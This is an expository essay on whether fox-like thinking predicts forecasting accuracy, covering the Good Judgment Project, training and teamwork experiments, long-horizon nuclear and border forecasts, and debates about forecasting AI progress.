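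## Does thinking style itself predict accuracy?

Tetlock's foxes forecast better than his hedgehogs, but he did not assign the experts to these groups, so the groups may have differed in ways that had little to do with style. For example, the foxes might have been more intelligent or put more effort into their answers. A later, much larger project gives some idea of how much style matters compared with other factors.

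From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research branch of the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, held a forecasting tournament between five university-based groups. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project's best method of combining forecasts beat the simple average of forecasts from untrained volunteers working alone by 60%, and the other groups by 40%.

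### What the tournament measured

Mellers and colleagues analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 of the project's volunteers made on 199 questions during the first two years. All the volunteers had at least a bachelor's degree, and almost two-thirds had some postgraduate training. The questions stayed open for 109 days on average. Forecasters received new Brier scores each time a question closed, and leaderboards showed the top performers. Lower Brier scores are better, and the volunteers averaged 0.30, while spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored 0.53.

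Some volunteers were consistently more skilled than others, and thinking style might explain the difference. After the first 25 questions had closed, the researchers picked the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters. Over the remaining questions, the best group stayed ahead by an average of more than half a standard deviation.

Before each season, the volunteers took a set of tests that included three measures of thinking style. The first was a seven-item questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking, meaning willingness to consider evidence against one's own view. The second was an eleven-item measure of the need for closure. The third replaced Tetlock's thirteen questions with one. Volunteers read a summary of Berlin's distinction and said whether they were more like a hedgehog or a fox when making predictions.

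The table shows each measure's correlation with forecasting error. A negative figure means that people with more of the trait tended to make smaller errors.

| Measure | Correlation with error |
|---|---|
| Describing oneself as more of a hedgehog | 0.09 |
| Need for closure | 0.03 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.10 |
| Training in probability | −0.17 |
| Intelligence | −0.22 |
| Political knowledge | −0.22 |
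| Working in a team | −0.30 |
| Time spent deliberating | −0.30 |
| Frequency of updating | −0.49 |

Self-described hedgehogs were slightly less accurate than foxes. The correlation between thinking style and accuracy was 0.09. If both follow a bell curve, the more fox-like of two randomly chosen volunteers would be more accurate about 53% of the time. The one who updated forecasts more often would be more accurate about 66% of the time.

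This comparison favors people who updated their forecasts, though. The scores averaged each person's errors over all the days a question was open, so people got credit for revising their forecasts after hearing news. When Mellers and colleagues scored only first forecasts, the effect of updating disappeared, while the other associations remained strong.

### A small correlation on an odd scale

Mellers and colleagues counted only open-minded thinking as a significant measure of style, but the fox question's coefficient is almost the same size, and they report no separate test for it. If all 743 volunteers answered, a correlation of at least 0.09 in either direction would appear by chance only about 1.4% of the time, below the usual 5% limit, and the margin of error is about 0.07 either way. These figures can't show that open-minded thinking predicts accuracy while being a fox does not.

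The reported fox scores don't match the scale the paper describes. It says answers ran from 1, very fox-like, to 5, very hedgehog-like, but lists a lowest score of 1.9 and a highest of 6. A single question with five whole-number answers can't produce either figure. They look more like averages of several answers on a longer scale. Mellers and colleagues interpreted the mean of 3.82 as showing that the volunteers saw themselves as slightly hedgehog-like, but on a seven-point scale, which the other two questionnaires used, it would be slightly on the fox side. The direction of the correlation is probably right, because people who scored as hedgehogs also had a greater need for closure, which fits Tetlock's account of the two styles.

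Crude measurement also makes correlations look weaker than they are. The usual correction is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other),

where a reliability of 1 means no random error. The accuracy scores had a reliability of 0.88 and the questionnaire on open-minded thinking 0.65, so its −0.10 would correspond to a true correlation of about −0.13. Nobody can calculate the reliability of a single question from one set of answers. If it were 0.5, the fox correlation would rise from 0.09 to about 0.14, which is still small.

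The choice of volunteers may have weakened the correlations further. They averaged 5.91 on the 1-to-7 scale for open-minded thinking and nobody scored below 4, so the project had almost no closed-minded people. If scores in the wider population vary twice as much, the relationship that gives a correlation of −0.10 among the volunteers would give about −0.20 among people in general. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, makes the same point about the volunteers' intelligence, which was also well above average.

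### Neither a confirmation nor a failure to replicate

Tetlock's correlation was probably larger than the tournament's 0.09, because it was significant at the 1% level, which with 284 experts requires a correlation of at least about 0.15. But the margin of error for the tournament's correlation runs from about 0.02 to 0.16, so the true effect there could have been similar in size to Tetlock's or close to zero.

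The tournament studies also tested different people in different conditions. Tetlock's hedgehogs were professionals and did worst in their own fields. The tournament forecasters were volunteers, and their questions covered so many subjects, from Ebola to the gap between German and Spanish bond yields, that none of them can have been a specialist in more than a few. If hedgehogs go wrong mainly by using their expertise to defend a theory, the tournament was poorly suited to detecting it.

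Ideology was also less relevant to the subjects of the questions. A Marxist and a libertarian may disagree about whether a market economy will collapse within five years, but neither theory is much help in predicting whether the price of Brent crude will pass $115 within a few weeks. Some questions were more political, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January 2012, but even then a volunteer could do well by noticing how little time was left.

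Feedback may have mattered most. Tetlock's experts were not competing, while the volunteers could see their scores and rankings. Tetlock and colleagues report that the project's forecasters showed about as little overconfidence as weather forecasters. Overconfidence was a large part of why Tetlock's hedgehogs did worse, so regular scoring could have removed much of their disadvantage without changing how they thought about politics. The tournament may therefore show how hedgehogs forecast when they are scored, which differs from how they behave on television.

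The tournament found a small difference in the expected direction, so it is too strong to say either that it confirmed the finding or that the finding failed to replicate. Tetlock and colleagues wrote that thinking styles such as open-mindedness had been shown to play a "significant" role. This is true in the statistical sense but rather generous to the evidence, since a correlation of −0.10 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in accuracy.

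### Are foxes just cleverer or harder-working?

The correlations among the volunteers' traits give a rough answer. Write f for the fox question, e for error and z for a third trait, such as intelligence. The correlation between f and e that remains after allowing for z is

(r_fe − r_fz × r_ez) ÷ √((1 − r_fz²) × (1 − r_ez²)).

Hedgehogs scored very slightly higher than foxes on the main intelligence test, Raven's matrices, in which people complete visual patterns (the correlation between hedgehog style and score was 0.05). People with higher scores tended to make smaller forecasting errors (a correlation of −0.23). Controlling for test scores raises the correlation between hedgehog style and error from 0.09 to about 0.10, so intelligence, at least as this test measures it, does not explain the foxes' small advantage.

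| Trait allowed for | Its correlation with hedgehog style | Remaining correlation between hedgehog style and error |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.09 |
| Raven's matrices | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Frequency of updating | −0.02 | 0.09 |
| Political knowledge, second-year test | −0.09 | 0.07 |
| Time spent deliberating | −0.08 | 0.07 |

Foxes updated their forecasts only slightly more often than hedgehogs, which is surprising because readiness to revise is part of what Tetlock means by a fox. Perhaps people who call themselves foxes change their minds no more often than anyone else, or how often people updated may mainly reflect how often they visited the website. Knowledge and deliberation account for a little of the foxes' advantage. But these calculations adjust for only one trait at a time and use rounded figures, and the starting correlation is so small that they can't show much.

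Open-minded thinking overlaps more with ability. It correlated at 0.22 with an extended Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. Controlling for that test reduces the correlation between open-mindedness and error from −0.10 to about −0.07. When Mellers and colleagues included intelligence, political knowledge, training and teamwork in one regression, open-minded thinking was no longer significant. In a larger model that also included updating and deliberation, it was barely significant, with a coefficient of −0.07.

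The questionnaire came from earlier laboratory work. In *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013) asked people to estimate uncertain quantities and varied how much control they had over the information they could collect first. Open-minded people searched longer and made more accurate estimates. This suggests that thinking style could improve accuracy by leading people to gather more information, but there was little sign of such an effect in the tournament, where open-minded thinking had a correlation of only 0.05 with both updating and deliberation.

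Another analysis of the project's data, *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016), looked at each of the four years separately and found that open-minded thinking did not significantly predict accuracy in any of them. However, each of these analyses included only about 180 to 350 people. If the true correlation is −0.10, a sample of 300 would produce a significant result only about 40% of the time. The four nonsignificant results are a reason to doubt that the effect is large, but the analyses could easily have missed a small effect.

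### What training and teamwork changed

A correlation between fox-like thinking and accuracy could come from an unmeasured trait, such as curiosity, that causes both. Randomly assigning people to receive training avoids this problem, because the trained and untrained groups should contain about equal numbers of curious people. A lasting difference in accuracy between large groups can then be attributed to the training.

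In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly gave some volunteers about 45 minutes of training. Those who took the probability module learned to look for comparable past cases, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. The researchers also randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, whose members could share news, explain their forecasts and criticise one another's reasoning. In the first year, some of those working alone could see the distribution of others' forecasts. They did better than people who could not see it, but worse than teams.

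The table gives average Brier scores in the second year for questions that stayed open at least a month.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Teamwork improved accuracy throughout the time a question was open. Training helped people working alone, but it clearly helped teams only in the middle of that period. Both effects remained after Mellers and colleagues controlled for how often people updated their forecasts and when they first answered.

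The superforecasters' scores are a different kind of evidence because they combine existing skill with the benefits of good teammates. The project picked the most accurate 2% of the first year's forecasters and put them in teams together. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Tetlock's book on superforecasters adds that the 2% cutoff was arbitrary and that the data show no natural gap between these people and everyone else.

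In the first year, some volunteers received a different module, which taught them to imagine several possible futures. A similar exercise had made Tetlock's foxes less accurate, because they found too many scenarios plausible. The tournament module improved accuracy, though less than probability training did. It warned people against predicting too much change and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that total more than 100%. Open-mindedness seems to need safeguards like these to be useful in forecasting.

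Chang and colleagues found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of the four years. In the last year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of ten principles they had used. Those who ticked "comparison classes", meaning sets of similar past cases, did better, while those who ticked "other perspectives", which sounds the most fox-like of the ten, did worse.

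These ticks are weaker evidence than the experiment, because people chose which principles to use. Kokotajlo wonders whether comparison classes look good only because questions with an obvious comparison are easier. Chang and colleagues compared each forecast with others on the same question, which addresses much of this worry. But more skilled forecasters may still have been more likely to think of a comparison, and people may have looked for other perspectives mainly when they were already confused.

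Training seems to have worked mostly by making forecasts less erratic. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) separates three sources of error, using the example of forecasting whether two tosses of a fair coin will both come up heads. The probability starts at 25%. Learning the result of the first toss is information, and the forecast should change to 0% or 50%. Believing that the coin lands heads 60% of the time is bias, which leads to a forecast of 36%. Noise is changing the forecast to 0% or 50% because of an unrelated toss.

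In an analysis of forecasts made 30 days before a question closed, nearly all the benefit of training people who worked alone came from reducing noise. This lowered their Brier score by about 6%, while reducing bias lowered it by less than 1% and additional information had no effect. When trained people worked in teams, less noise lowered the score by a further 8%, less bias by 6% and more information by 4%. The project had told teams to be actively open-minded and to deal with arguments they disliked, which may be why only teamwork clearly reduced bias.

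Ideology may still have mattered even though noise was the bigger problem. Satopää and colleagues use "bias" for a general tendency to overestimate or underestimate the chance of change. A hedgehog whose theory makes their forecasts too high on some questions and too low on others could have little bias in this sense, and the model would count most of those errors as noise.

The experiments show that some habits improve forecasts whoever adopts them. They can't show that a fox's general outlook improves forecasts, because the project randomly assigned lessons and working arrangements, not outlooks. Some of the lessons were fox-like, such as averaging different estimates, but others were not. A forecaster who finds one good comparison class and applies its base rate is relying on a single idea, much like the extrapolation rules that were more accurate than Tetlock's foxes.

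### What forecasters wrote

People may be poor judges of their own thinking style, as Berlin thought Tolstoy was. Forecasters in these tournaments also explained their predictions in writing, so researchers can study their reasoning without asking them to describe themselves.

*Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) used software to score these explanations. One program estimated the probability that an explanation used a comparison class. For example, when asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019, one forecaster speculated about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored. Another used a comparison class, noting that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017.

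A second program rated complexity from 1 to 7 and distinguished two kinds. Dialectical complexity means dealing with conflicting points, while elaborative complexity means adding more reasons for the same conclusion. Gardner and Tetlock noticed a similar contrast between foxes who say "however" and hedgehogs who say "moreover".

The researchers first studied 485 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who wrote about 27,500 explanations for a tournament in 2019. Dialectical complexity had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy, and comparison classes had one of 0.18. (Positive figures are good here because they refer to accuracy, not error.) Elaborative complexity had a weaker correlation of 0.11, about the same as word count. They then studied about 69,000 explanations from the Good Judgment Project, where comparison classes had a correlation of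 0.32 with accuracy and dialectical complexity had one of 0.28.

These correlations are two or three times the one for the single fox question. Scoring what people write seems to detect useful habits better than asking about them. In the project's fourth year, the software's estimate of how much each forecaster used comparison classes correlated 0.33 with accuracy, compared with 0.15 for the forecasters' own reports. The two measures correlated only 0.29 with each other. If people are that unreliable about what they did on a particular question, they are unlikely to be much better at answering a general question about foxes and hedgehogs.

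Using tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" was only weakly correlated with accuracy, at 0.17 in the 2019 tournament and 0.03 in the Good Judgment Project. Trained forecasters used fewer of these words, although training made people more accurate.

Effort could explain part of these results, since people who put in more effort tend to write more, and longer explanations have more room for conflicting points. In the 2019 data, word count correlated at 0.12 with accuracy and at more than 0.70 with both comparison classes and complexity. If its correlation with dialectical complexity was 0.75, the formula used above gives a correlation of about 0.17 between dialectical complexity and accuracy after controlling for length. So length explains only a small part of these results. It is also an imperfect measure of effort, because someone could read for an hour and write two sentences.

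The larger correlations from the Good Judgment Project warrant more caution. Karvetski and colleagues calculated them across untrained individuals, trained teams and superforecasters together. Teams were more accurate and also wrote more dialectically, perhaps because their members expected someone to argue back. Combining the groups could therefore produce a correlation even if complexity made no difference to accuracy within any of them. The 2019 forecasters did not work in teams, so their correlations of about 0.2 are probably a better guide.

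Even the best forecasters' explanations were fairly simple. An untrained individual's 50-word explanation would score about 1.6 for dialectical complexity under the paper's regression, and a superforecaster's typical 83-word explanation would score about 2. A score of 2 means the explanation acknowledges other views only implicitly, while one that explicitly develops two perspectives scores 3. Good forecasters' explanations may differ from mediocre forecasters' by only a sentence about why the forecast could be wrong.

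### Cause or symptom

Thinking style may improve accuracy by encouraging habits such as looking for comparisons and taking objections seriously. The training experiments show that teaching such habits together improves accuracy. But none of the experiments isolates the effect of weighing conflicting ideas, because the training covered several habits at once, and people working in teams shared news and felt peer pressure as well as hearing disagreement.

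A fox's style could also be a symptom of having no stake in the answer. Someone who doesn't care whether socialism succeeds can easily see both sides of a question about a socialist government, and has little reason to distort the forecast. Tetlock's study offers some evidence that this isn't the full explanation. Extreme views reduced the accuracy of hedgehogs much more than that of foxes, so style seems to have mattered even among people with strong opinions. Still, holding an extreme view is different from having a reputation that depends on it, and well-known hedgehogs often have both.

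Intelligence looks like a weak explanation for the foxes' advantage in the tournament, because foxes did no better than hedgehogs on the main intelligence test. Effort is harder to rule out, because nobody measured how much the volunteers read before they opened a question. A person who enjoys following the news could easily become both better informed and more aware of exceptions to any theory.

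Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning some forecasters to argue from one theory and others to weigh several, giving both groups the same information and time, and scoring them on the same questions. They would also need questions on which the theories lead to different forecasts. Otherwise, as with many of the tournament's questions, hedgehogs would have little opportunity to make the errors that come from relying on one theory.

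## Long horizons and events without precedent

Most of the forecasts on which Tetlock's foxes beat his hedgehogs came due within five years, and most questions in the later tournament ran for one to six months. Neither project can show whether foxes keep their advantage when forecasting decades ahead or when an event has no close parallel.

Tetlock and Gardner later wrote that the experts' accuracy had declined towards chance five years out. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found a smaller decline than that suggests. In the tournament, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance at picking the likelier answer to a yes-or-no question 375 days before it closed. Superforecasters did much better than chance at that range, and roughly as well as they did at 125 days.

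Most older predictions are too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast would be. Older predictions also rarely included probabilities.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked a few people to estimate the chance of events happening within 5, 10 and 25 years. He and his colleagues scored the answers after the last 25-year period ended in 2022. To be fair to the forecasters, the researchers scored only slow-moving subjects, where change is rare but not unheard of.

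Participants forecast which countries would test a nuclear weapon and declare that they had one. In 1988, 13 people, including four specialists in nuclear weapons or their spread, judged 21 candidates. In 1997, 34 people, including 11 specialists, judged a slightly different list of 21. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions, on which nine of them were specialists. In each case, the rest were generalists, well-educated people who worked on other things.

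India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, which counts as five changes among the 42 questions because two of the countries were on both lists. Nine of the 40 border questions ended in a change, including Sudan's break-up and Russia's seizure of Ukrainian territory. Lower Brier scores are better. The study reports them on a scale from 0 to 1, so the table doubles them.

| Subject and horizon | Share that changed | Specialists | Generalists | Always predict no change | Base rate |
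|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.34 |

The specialists on nuclear weapons did better than the generalists at every horizon, while the specialists on borders had no advantage. Both groups beat the base rate at 10 and 25 years, even though the researchers calculated that rate from outcomes the forecasters could not have known. In Tetlock's main study, simple extrapolation rules had beaten the average fox. In this study, the rules gave every country the same chance of change, while people could give different chances to countries such as Pakistan and Sweden.

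The nuclear specialists' advantage was mostly in discrimination. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to the others, compared with 52% and 13% from the generalists. They also raised fewer false alarms. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 15 times out of 66, compared with 37 out of 83 for generalists.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues to commentaries on the study, reports discrimination on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Between the 5-year and 25-year forecasts, discrimination fell from 0.98 to 0.97 for the nuclear specialists and from 0.93 to 0.89 for the generalists. On borders, it fell from 0.86 to 0.75. Forecasts get worse over longer horizons, but how quickly depends on the subject.

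### A small study without a measure of style

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their study. The samples were small and the measures of expertise crude. Forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so someone who thought a risk was 3% had to choose between 0% and 10%. Zero made up 65% of all answers. The researchers also concede that they asked easy questions in a calm period of history.

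The nuclear result also rests on fewer independent events than its main test assumes. The test treats 126 combinations of candidate, year and horizon as separate cases, but they cover only 22 countries and one question about terrorist groups. A specialist who saw in 1997 that Pakistan was close to a nuclear test could score better on all three horizons. The test put the probability of such a difference arising by chance at less than one in a thousand, but because the cases overlap, the true probability must be higher than the test calculated.

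The bigger limitation for the dispute between foxes and hedgehogs is that the study did not measure thinking style. It compared people who knew a subject well with people who did not, and either group could have contained more foxes.

Tetlock and colleagues nevertheless suggest in their reply that the better nuclear forecasters were probably "eclectic foxes". They draw on the political scientist Etel Solingen, who thinks the generalists reasoned like neorealists. Neorealism holds that no authority stands above states, so each must see to its own defence. If states cannot rely on their protectors forever, many more of them should eventually want nuclear weapons. Generalists did give higher probabilities than specialists to six of the eight non-nuclear states that would be candidates under this theory, such as Japan and Saudi Arabia.

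But these figures look more like the estimates of people who knew less and stayed nearer the middle than of people applying one theory too confidently. Over 25 years, generalists' estimates for those eight states averaged about 4 percentage points higher than specialists' estimates. They were also 4 points higher for the 12 other candidates that never went nuclear, which neorealism does not flag, and about 20 points lower for India, Pakistan and North Korea, which it would flag.

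### Why a causal model may suit nuclear weapons

A nuclear programme has few decision-makers and takes years. It has to pass through known technical steps, such as enriching uranium, so a specialist who knows how far a country has got can rule out many completion dates. In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, a commentary on the study, Poast suggests that newspaper readers miss or misread such details and overestimate how easy a bomb is to build. He thinks border disputes are easier for outsiders to understand.

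Forecasters can also use a causal model to decide how to combine the evidence. Suppose a country needs the technical means, a strong motive and leaders who can withstand outside pressure to build a nuclear weapon. A country with only the first two would have a chance close to zero, but someone who simply counts cues might see it as two-thirds of the way there. Japan has had the means for decades, and specialists gave it a 5% chance of building a weapon within 25 years, while generalists gave it 10%.

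But the specialists were working from more than one big idea. One explained in 1997 that many states could build a bomb but powerful forces deterred them. The forecaster expected nationalism to overcome sanctions in South Asia and North Korea, but was unsure about the Middle East because Israel and the United States were watching. Tetlock and colleagues think a few questions would capture most of this reasoning: whether a country has an active programme, whether it sees a threat to its existence, and whether reassurance or pressure could stop it. This causal model has several inputs, and a forecaster has to know the region to fill them in.

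Border changes have no comparable list of steps. They may follow a referendum, a civil war or an invasion, and a specialist on Quebec may know little about Eritrea. Tetlock and colleagues report that the political scientist Daniel Treisman, in another commentary, argues that expertise helps most when causes are fairly regular but not obvious. He says generalists also notice causes that are too regular, while nobody notices those that are too irregular.

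A longer horizon can make forecasting easier, since a theory that is useless for predicting next year may still be informative about the next two decades. In earlier research, Treisman found that richer countries were more likely to become democratic over periods of 10 to 20 years, but not necessarily over shorter ones. He proposes that development has this effect when something disrupts the regime, such as a change of leader. If such a disruption has a 10% chance of happening each year, it probably won't happen this year, but it has an 88% chance of happening within 20 years.

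### Learning without feedback

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied how fire commanders make decisions, admired experts' intuition, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting its failures. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment has to be regular enough to provide valid cues, and people need enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions, and some could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did. Stock traders don't meet the first, because a share's price should already reflect any useful public information.

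Kahneman and Klein thought long-term political forecasting failed the first condition too, and called the task "simply impossible". They asked readers to imagine the twentieth century if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all been conceived as girls. This is a good argument against forecasting the whole course of a century, but it doesn't rule out narrower forecasts. The nuclear forecasts suggest that some people can tell which of 21 countries is most likely to build a bomb.

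Those specialists can't have learned from feedback on 25-year forecasts, since a career is long enough for only one or two. Their success is therefore hard to explain as trained intuition. They more likely relied on knowledge that other people had tested more quickly. For example, an engineer finds out within months whether a centrifuge works, and a political forecaster can use that result.

How well each style does depends on which condition fails. If events are irregular, theory and cues are both nearly useless, and hedgehogs should lose more accuracy than foxes because their forecasts are more extreme.

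When events are regular but feedback is scarce, it is less clear which style does better. A fox may have noticed 15 relevant cues but have no way to learn how much weight each deserves. A hedgehog with the right theory would do better, but one with the wrong theory would also go uncorrected and would probably feel just as sure of it. Kahneman and Klein point out that people's confidence often depends on how consistent their information seems rather than on how good it is. Interpreting everything through a single theory makes information seem consistent, so it can make a hedgehog overconfident, and overlapping cues can do the same to a fox.

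### When the process changes

A base rate is useful only while the process that produced it continues. Suppose a border has had a 1% chance of changing in any year, until an empire collapses and the chance rises to 10%. A forecaster using the old rate would put the chance of a change over the next five years at about 5%, when the true figure is 41%. This error adds 0.26 to the expected Brier score.

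Forecasters who watch all 20 borders could notice the break fairly quickly, because two changes in one year are about 18 times as likely at the new rate as at the old one. If they watch only one border, they may see no clear sign of the break until that border changes.

Long forecasts depend heavily on the assumption that nothing breaks. If an event has probability f in each period and the risk stays constant, its probability over n periods is

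1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

A constant 10% risk every five years compounds to 19% over ten years and 41% over 25. Tetlock and colleagues found that forecasters usually raised their estimates less than this, and that the nuclear specialists came closest to compounding the risk correctly. This helped them in a calm period, but the researchers suspect that people who compound a constant risk so carefully could do badly if the risk suddenly surged.

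A theory is attractive at such moments because it explains why the old pattern held, and so offers a way to judge whether it will continue. But the theory's own assumptions may also fail. After the Cold War, the neorealist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to violence on a scale not seen since 1945. There were wars in the Balkans and later in Ukraine, but the western and central European powers did not fight one another. Poast defends the forecast because Mearsheimer had made it conditional on NATO dissolving, and NATO expanded instead. He calls it "quite accurate", which is too generous, since the condition was never met and the forecast was therefore never tested. Anyone using the theory to predict whether Europe would stay peaceful also had to predict whether NATO would dissolve.

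An event that has never happened, such as a nuclear war between two armed states or an upheaval caused by very capable AI, has no record of its own to extrapolate from. In 1997, Tetlock and colleagues asked forecasters to estimate the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which had not happened since 1945. Nuclear specialists gave an average of 5% over ten years and 40% over a century, while the other forecasters gave 13% and 42%. People who thought deterrence was fragile saw much more danger, so many of these forecasts probably came from a theory of deterrence.

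No war broke out, so the people who trusted deterrence scored better. If one had broken out by 2007, the specialists would have averaged 1.70 across the 10-year and 25-year questions, and the others 1.46. Neither result would show the true risk. Even if the risk had been 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance of 25 years without a war.

Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for catastrophes. A forecaster who gave probability f to an event that happens scores −ln(f), so lower scores are again better. If a catastrophe occurs, someone who said 1% scores 4.6 and someone who said 0.1% scores 6.9. Their Brier scores would be almost identical, at 1.96 and 1.996. Logarithmic scoring gives people a stronger reason to distinguish small risks, but it doesn't give them the experience they would need to distinguish them well.

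### Bets between schools of thought

Supporters and critics of a theory can usually explain away results that go against them. Tetlock and colleagues therefore want rival schools to agree on the terms of a test beforehand. Each side would first have to describe the other's view to the other's satisfaction. They would then design a study together, limit the excuses they could make afterwards and state how far each possible result should change their minds. To keep the questions fair, each side could nominate some that it expected the other to find difficult. Reviewers would mark down anyone who backed out of a bet without offering a testable reason.

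In their example, sceptics who think long-range expertise is worthless bet against people who think it sometimes helps. The sceptics might expect an advantage of 0 standard deviations, give or take 0.1, and their opponents 0.2, give or take 0.15. The nuclear specialists' advantage was 0.4. If both ranges follow a bell curve and 0.4 is exact, that result is about 800 times as likely on the opponents' view as on the sceptics'.

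That figure shrinks quickly once the 0.4 is treated as an estimate. The result would favour the second view by about 34 to 1 if the 126 cases were independent, but by about 3 to 1 if they carried only as much information as 23 independent cases, one for each candidate. Two honest people could disagree about whether the study had settled anything, which is a good reason to agree on the calculation before seeing the result.

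Tetlock applies a similar idea to theories of world politics in *Tracking Forecasting Accuracy of Geopolitical Schools of Thought* (2024). He argues that a neorealist's forecasting record is weak evidence about whether neorealism is true, because so many other things affect events. The record is much better evidence of how far to trust that person's claims about what a policy will do. It could also help researchers learn how good forecasters combine general laws with knowledge of particular places.

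Bets on final outcomes alone would miss some of what forecasters understand. Tetlock and colleagues imagine one forecaster in 1997 who gave North Korea's regime a 20% chance of surviving ten years and, if it survived, a 90% chance of going nuclear. Another gave 90% and 20%. Both forecasts imply an 18% chance that the regime would survive and go nuclear, so both score 1.34 when North Korea tests a bomb in 2006. Scoring each step would show that the first forecaster understood the weapons programme better and the second understood the regime better.

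## One model or many cues in forecasts of AI

Some people who forecast the future of AI think a forecast that rests on one argument or one historical analogy deserves less trust, because Tetlock's hedgehogs were less accurate than his foxes. Others think that collecting many loose considerations is a way to avoid the harder work of understanding how AI develops.

One can easily argue for giving less weight to predictions that AI will soon transform or destroy the world. The arguments for these predictions usually have several steps, and the people who make them often know a lot about AI. Tetlock's hedgehogs did worst in the fields they knew best, and daily news about AI gives a committed theorist plenty of supporting facts.

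To discount a hedgehog's forecast, a reader needs another estimate to move it towards. If a hedgehog gives a government a 90% chance of falling, and 20% of comparable governments fell, the reader can settle on a figure between the two. Nobody has such a base rate for AI that can do any job a person can. The finding about hedgehogs is also a reason to doubt people who are certain that current methods are about to stop working, so it does not favour slow progress over fast.

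### What foxes may overlook

Rob Bensinger argues in *A common failure for foxes* that people who pride themselves on being foxes focus too much on claims that are easy to check and too little on claims that are harder to check but matter more. They may study a randomised trial that is conclusive but barely relevant, and neglect an informal argument that bears directly on the question. Bensinger thinks they do this partly because firm facts are comforting and give a quick feeling of progress. Someone who only reports facts also never has to defend a personal judgement.

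In his example, one activity would raise a person's confidence in a hypothesis from 50% to 95%, and another would raise their confidence in a different hypothesis from 50% to 60%. If those probabilities are accurate, the first improves the expected Brier score from 0.5 to 0.095 and the second only from 0.5 to 0.48. By this measure, the second activity is the better choice only if its question matters more than 20 times as much. Whether AI could cause a catastrophe may well matter that much more than next year's score on a coding test.

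One reader replied that evaluating trials is good practice because it provides feedback, and that the people who do it best also tend to judge vaguer claims well. Another suspected that general ability explains both skills. Bensinger accepted that practice helps, but thought people should practise on physics, botany or the history of Poland, because they would be less tempted to think that the facts they had collected answered their questions about AI.

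In the longest reply, a forecaster wrote that good forecasters weigh vague evidence all the time. For example, this forecaster slightly changed a forecast after hearing a rumour that Ukraine might use a dirty bomb, and the forecast's score would later show whether the change was wise. Forecasters can also approach a vague subject by asking many specific questions about it. The forecaster wrote that the forecasting site Metaculus had much better questions about AI than it used to, because people had added measures from different angles.

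This is a good answer for forecasts that can be checked soon. A rumour about a bomb proves true or false within months, so forecasters who overreact to rumours can learn to stop. Forecasters don't get that kind of correction when they argue about what AI will do in 2060.

The same forecaster used "fox" to mean a generalist with a good record. Another reader objected that this definition makes the comparison unfair, since a fox could also forecast badly. A third thought that forecasting and building models are different skills, because forecasters choose between existing hypotheses and model-builders come up with new ones. For example, somebody had to suggest that AI might speed up its own development before anyone could estimate how likely that was.

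### Reference classes and looser methods

Kokotajlo, who summarized the Good Judgment Project's findings in 2019, at first recommended that people thinking about AI use the "outside view" far more. Two years later, in *Taboo "Outside View"*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, he recommended that they stop using the term.

The outside view originally meant a forecast based on a reference class, or comparison class. Kokotajlo had since heard people use the term for extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and dismissing an idea because it sounded like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. One well-known model of when advanced AI would arrive is on both his list of things people call the outside view and his list of things they call the inside view.

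Kokotajlo worries that people trust the other methods because reference classes have a good reputation. An anonymous colleague had told him that nobody has seen AI suddenly take off, so "any attempt to understand it must use these outside view considerations". Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, since a reference class would require a record of earlier take-offs. He treats analogy as a separate method with lower standards, because the cases can be few and not very similar.

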